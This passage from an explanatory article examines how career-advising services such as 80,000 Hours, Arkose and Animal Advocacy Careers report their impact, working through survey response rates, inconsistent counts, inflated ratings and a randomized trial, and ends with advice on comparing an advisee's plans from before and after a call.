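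In an early survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) invited users to respond through social media, its blog, its newsletter and some individual emails, and analysed the 206 responses it had received after a month. Of these people, 63 (31%) said that engaging with 80,000 Hours had significantly changed their career plans and could describe the change, which makes this figure easier to check. About a third of the changes came from reading alone. The gap between the 31% and the 76% doesn't prove that either is wrong, because the 2014 survey included readers who never had a call. Asking about significant changes that people must describe will also produce fewer reported changes than asking about any change at all.

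The number of people helped is also unclear. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours said that it had helped over 5,000 people, and about two months later that it had spoken with over 8,000. Its advisers can't have met 3,000 new people in between, because at the start of the year they were planning about 300 calls a quarter, and 3,000 calls would take two and a half years at that rate. 80,000 Hours must have changed what it counted or replaced an old total.

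The yearly figures in 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 make the larger number plausible.

| Year | Advising calls | Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 284 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 831 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 1,423 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 1,507 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 1,317 | 6.03 |

These calls add up to 5,362. 80,000 Hours expected about 1,400 more in 2025, and 300 a quarter would add roughly 1,100 by late November 2026. That makes almost 7,900, not counting any calls from 2011 to 2019. So "over 8,000" is probably close to the number of calls in the organisation's whole history, which is a little higher than the number of people because some had more than one call. "Over 5,000" may have been out of date, or may have included only people whom 80,000 Hours thought it had helped.

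The ratings stayed within 0.15 points of each other while the number of calls rose fivefold. The advisers may have kept up their standards, but people may also give about six out of seven to any friendly, free conversation. Users gave 80,000 Hours' AI advisor an average of 6.0, almost the same as the human advisers received in 2024. Few people would consider the two equally useful to someone about to resign from a job, so such ratings are a poor basis for choosing between services.

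### What Arkose's response rate does to its result

Arkose reported that 78% of the people it advised said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. To its credit, it explained in a footnote that this meant 78% of the 52% who gave feedback. It advised 311 people, so about 126 of the roughly 162 who gave feedback reported this effect.

Nobody knows what the other 149 would have said. If all of them would have said no, the share of all participants who would say yes is 126 out of 311, or 41%. If all of them would have said yes, it is 275 out of 311, or 88%. In general, if a share *r* of people answer and a share *p* of those say yes, the true share lies between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). For Arkose, these are 0.52 × 0.78 = 0.41 and 0.41 + 0.48 = 0.89, which differs from 88% because of rounding.

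The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme. It is more likely to be below 78% than above it, because people who found the call useless were probably less inclined to fill in a form. Even the lower limit is respectable for a service that contacted many of its advisees without being asked. We can apply the same rule to 80,000 Hours by guessing its response rate. If 40% of advisees had answered, for example, its 76% figure could mean anything from 30% to 90% of all advisees.

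The 78% is best read as people's forecast about themselves, because they answered immediately after the call, before they had time to do anything. In an earlier report on its first 161 calls, Arkose described the question as asking how much people thought the call *would* change their involvement, and 79% of the 86 who answered expected their involvement to speed up.

Arkose asked people to fill in another form six months after the call. It posted the results as a graph when a commenter on its closing notice asked whether it tracked career changes and publications. It didn't describe the results in words, and it withheld individual successes to protect people's privacy. It would be useful to compare the same people's answers on the two forms to see how many of those who expected to speed up had done so.

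### Results from the other services

Besides the 85 or more career moves since its late-2024 grant, Probably Good recorded more than 190 changes of career plan, and more than 1,100 smaller actions, such as volunteering or attending an event, by over 380 people. Changes of plan were much more common than changes of job, but these totals don't give a success rate for calls. A reader asked how Probably Good separated these results from what would have happened anyway, particularly in a difficult job market.

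High Impact Professionals estimates that it supported more than 50 career transitions in 2025, mainly through its accelerator. Successif doesn't appear to have published a comparable count. In 2025 it wrote of practices that had supported "a majority of advisees in their transition success", which might mean that most advisees found new jobs, or that most of those who did had used these practices. An applicant can reasonably ask Successif which it meant, and how many of last year's advisees now work on AI risk.

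Animal Advocacy Careers reports the lowest figure. In a comment under *Why you should apply for career advising*, its staff corrected an overly generous summary of their work, saying they had held 100 calls in 2024 and knew of 8 resulting career changes so far. The service may be no worse than one that reports 76%, because that figure counts plans rather than actual career changes.

### What people would have done anyway

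Self-reported change can't show what a call caused, because nobody sees what the same person would have done without it. People ask for career advice when they are already thinking of changing, so many would have changed regardless. An engineer who had decided to leave her job in March may talk to an adviser in February, leave in March and report a change of career after the call. She may also give the adviser too much credit out of gratitude, or too little because she has forgotten who first mentioned her new employer. A former head of impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours described the same difficulties in its own case studies. Staff questioned people directly, which encourages flattering answers, and the same staff member might rate the same change differently at another time. For its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours used a stricter test, counting a change only if someone had taken a different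 job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they otherwise wouldn't have. Of the 1,021 respondents who said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 met this test, which still relied on people's guesses about what they would have done.

A comparison group helps with this problem. Animal Advocacy Careers randomly split its 134 applicants into two groups, inviting 68 to a call and telling the rest that it couldn't advise them. It held 62 calls. Six months after people applied, it asked both groups about their career plans and other outcomes. The invited group did better on career plans, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some other measures looked more promising. The staff had predicted better results.

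The trial also had a serious flaw. More people in the uninvited group failed to complete the second survey, so respondents in the two groups were no longer comparable. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which didn't rely on survey responses, and thought the results promising. But its staff had to judge how good each job was, and a year is a short time for a career change.

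### Comparing the two plans

Advisees can't know what they would have done without the call, but a plan written beforehand is the next best comparison. Without one, people tend to remember being less decided than they were and credit the adviser with ideas they already had. The table shows how the British official might compare her two plans.

| Before the call | A month later | Did the call matter? |
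|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI posting (60% sure) | Accepted | A little; she was already leaning that way |
| Apply to one think tank in the spring | Postponed for a year | Yes; the adviser explained what think tanks look for |
| No contacts in AI policy | Two conversations, a third arranged | Yes; one introduction led to the others |
| Take an online course in machine learning | Not started | No |

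An unchanged plan can also be a good result if the adviser tested it and the advisee can now say why it is right. *Why you should apply for career advising* reports that a call with Probably Good gave its writer, who had been unmotivated, a clearer plan and the motivation to act on it. Someone who gets the same benefit will see it in the tasks they have finished, though the plan itself may not have changed.

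If nothing has changed after a month and the decision is still open, asking another service a narrower question is more promising than a second call with the same one. If the adviser promised an introduction that never came, the obvious first step is to send a short reminder. A month is long enough to see whether someone has acted but too short to see the results, so both plans are worth reviewing again after six months.
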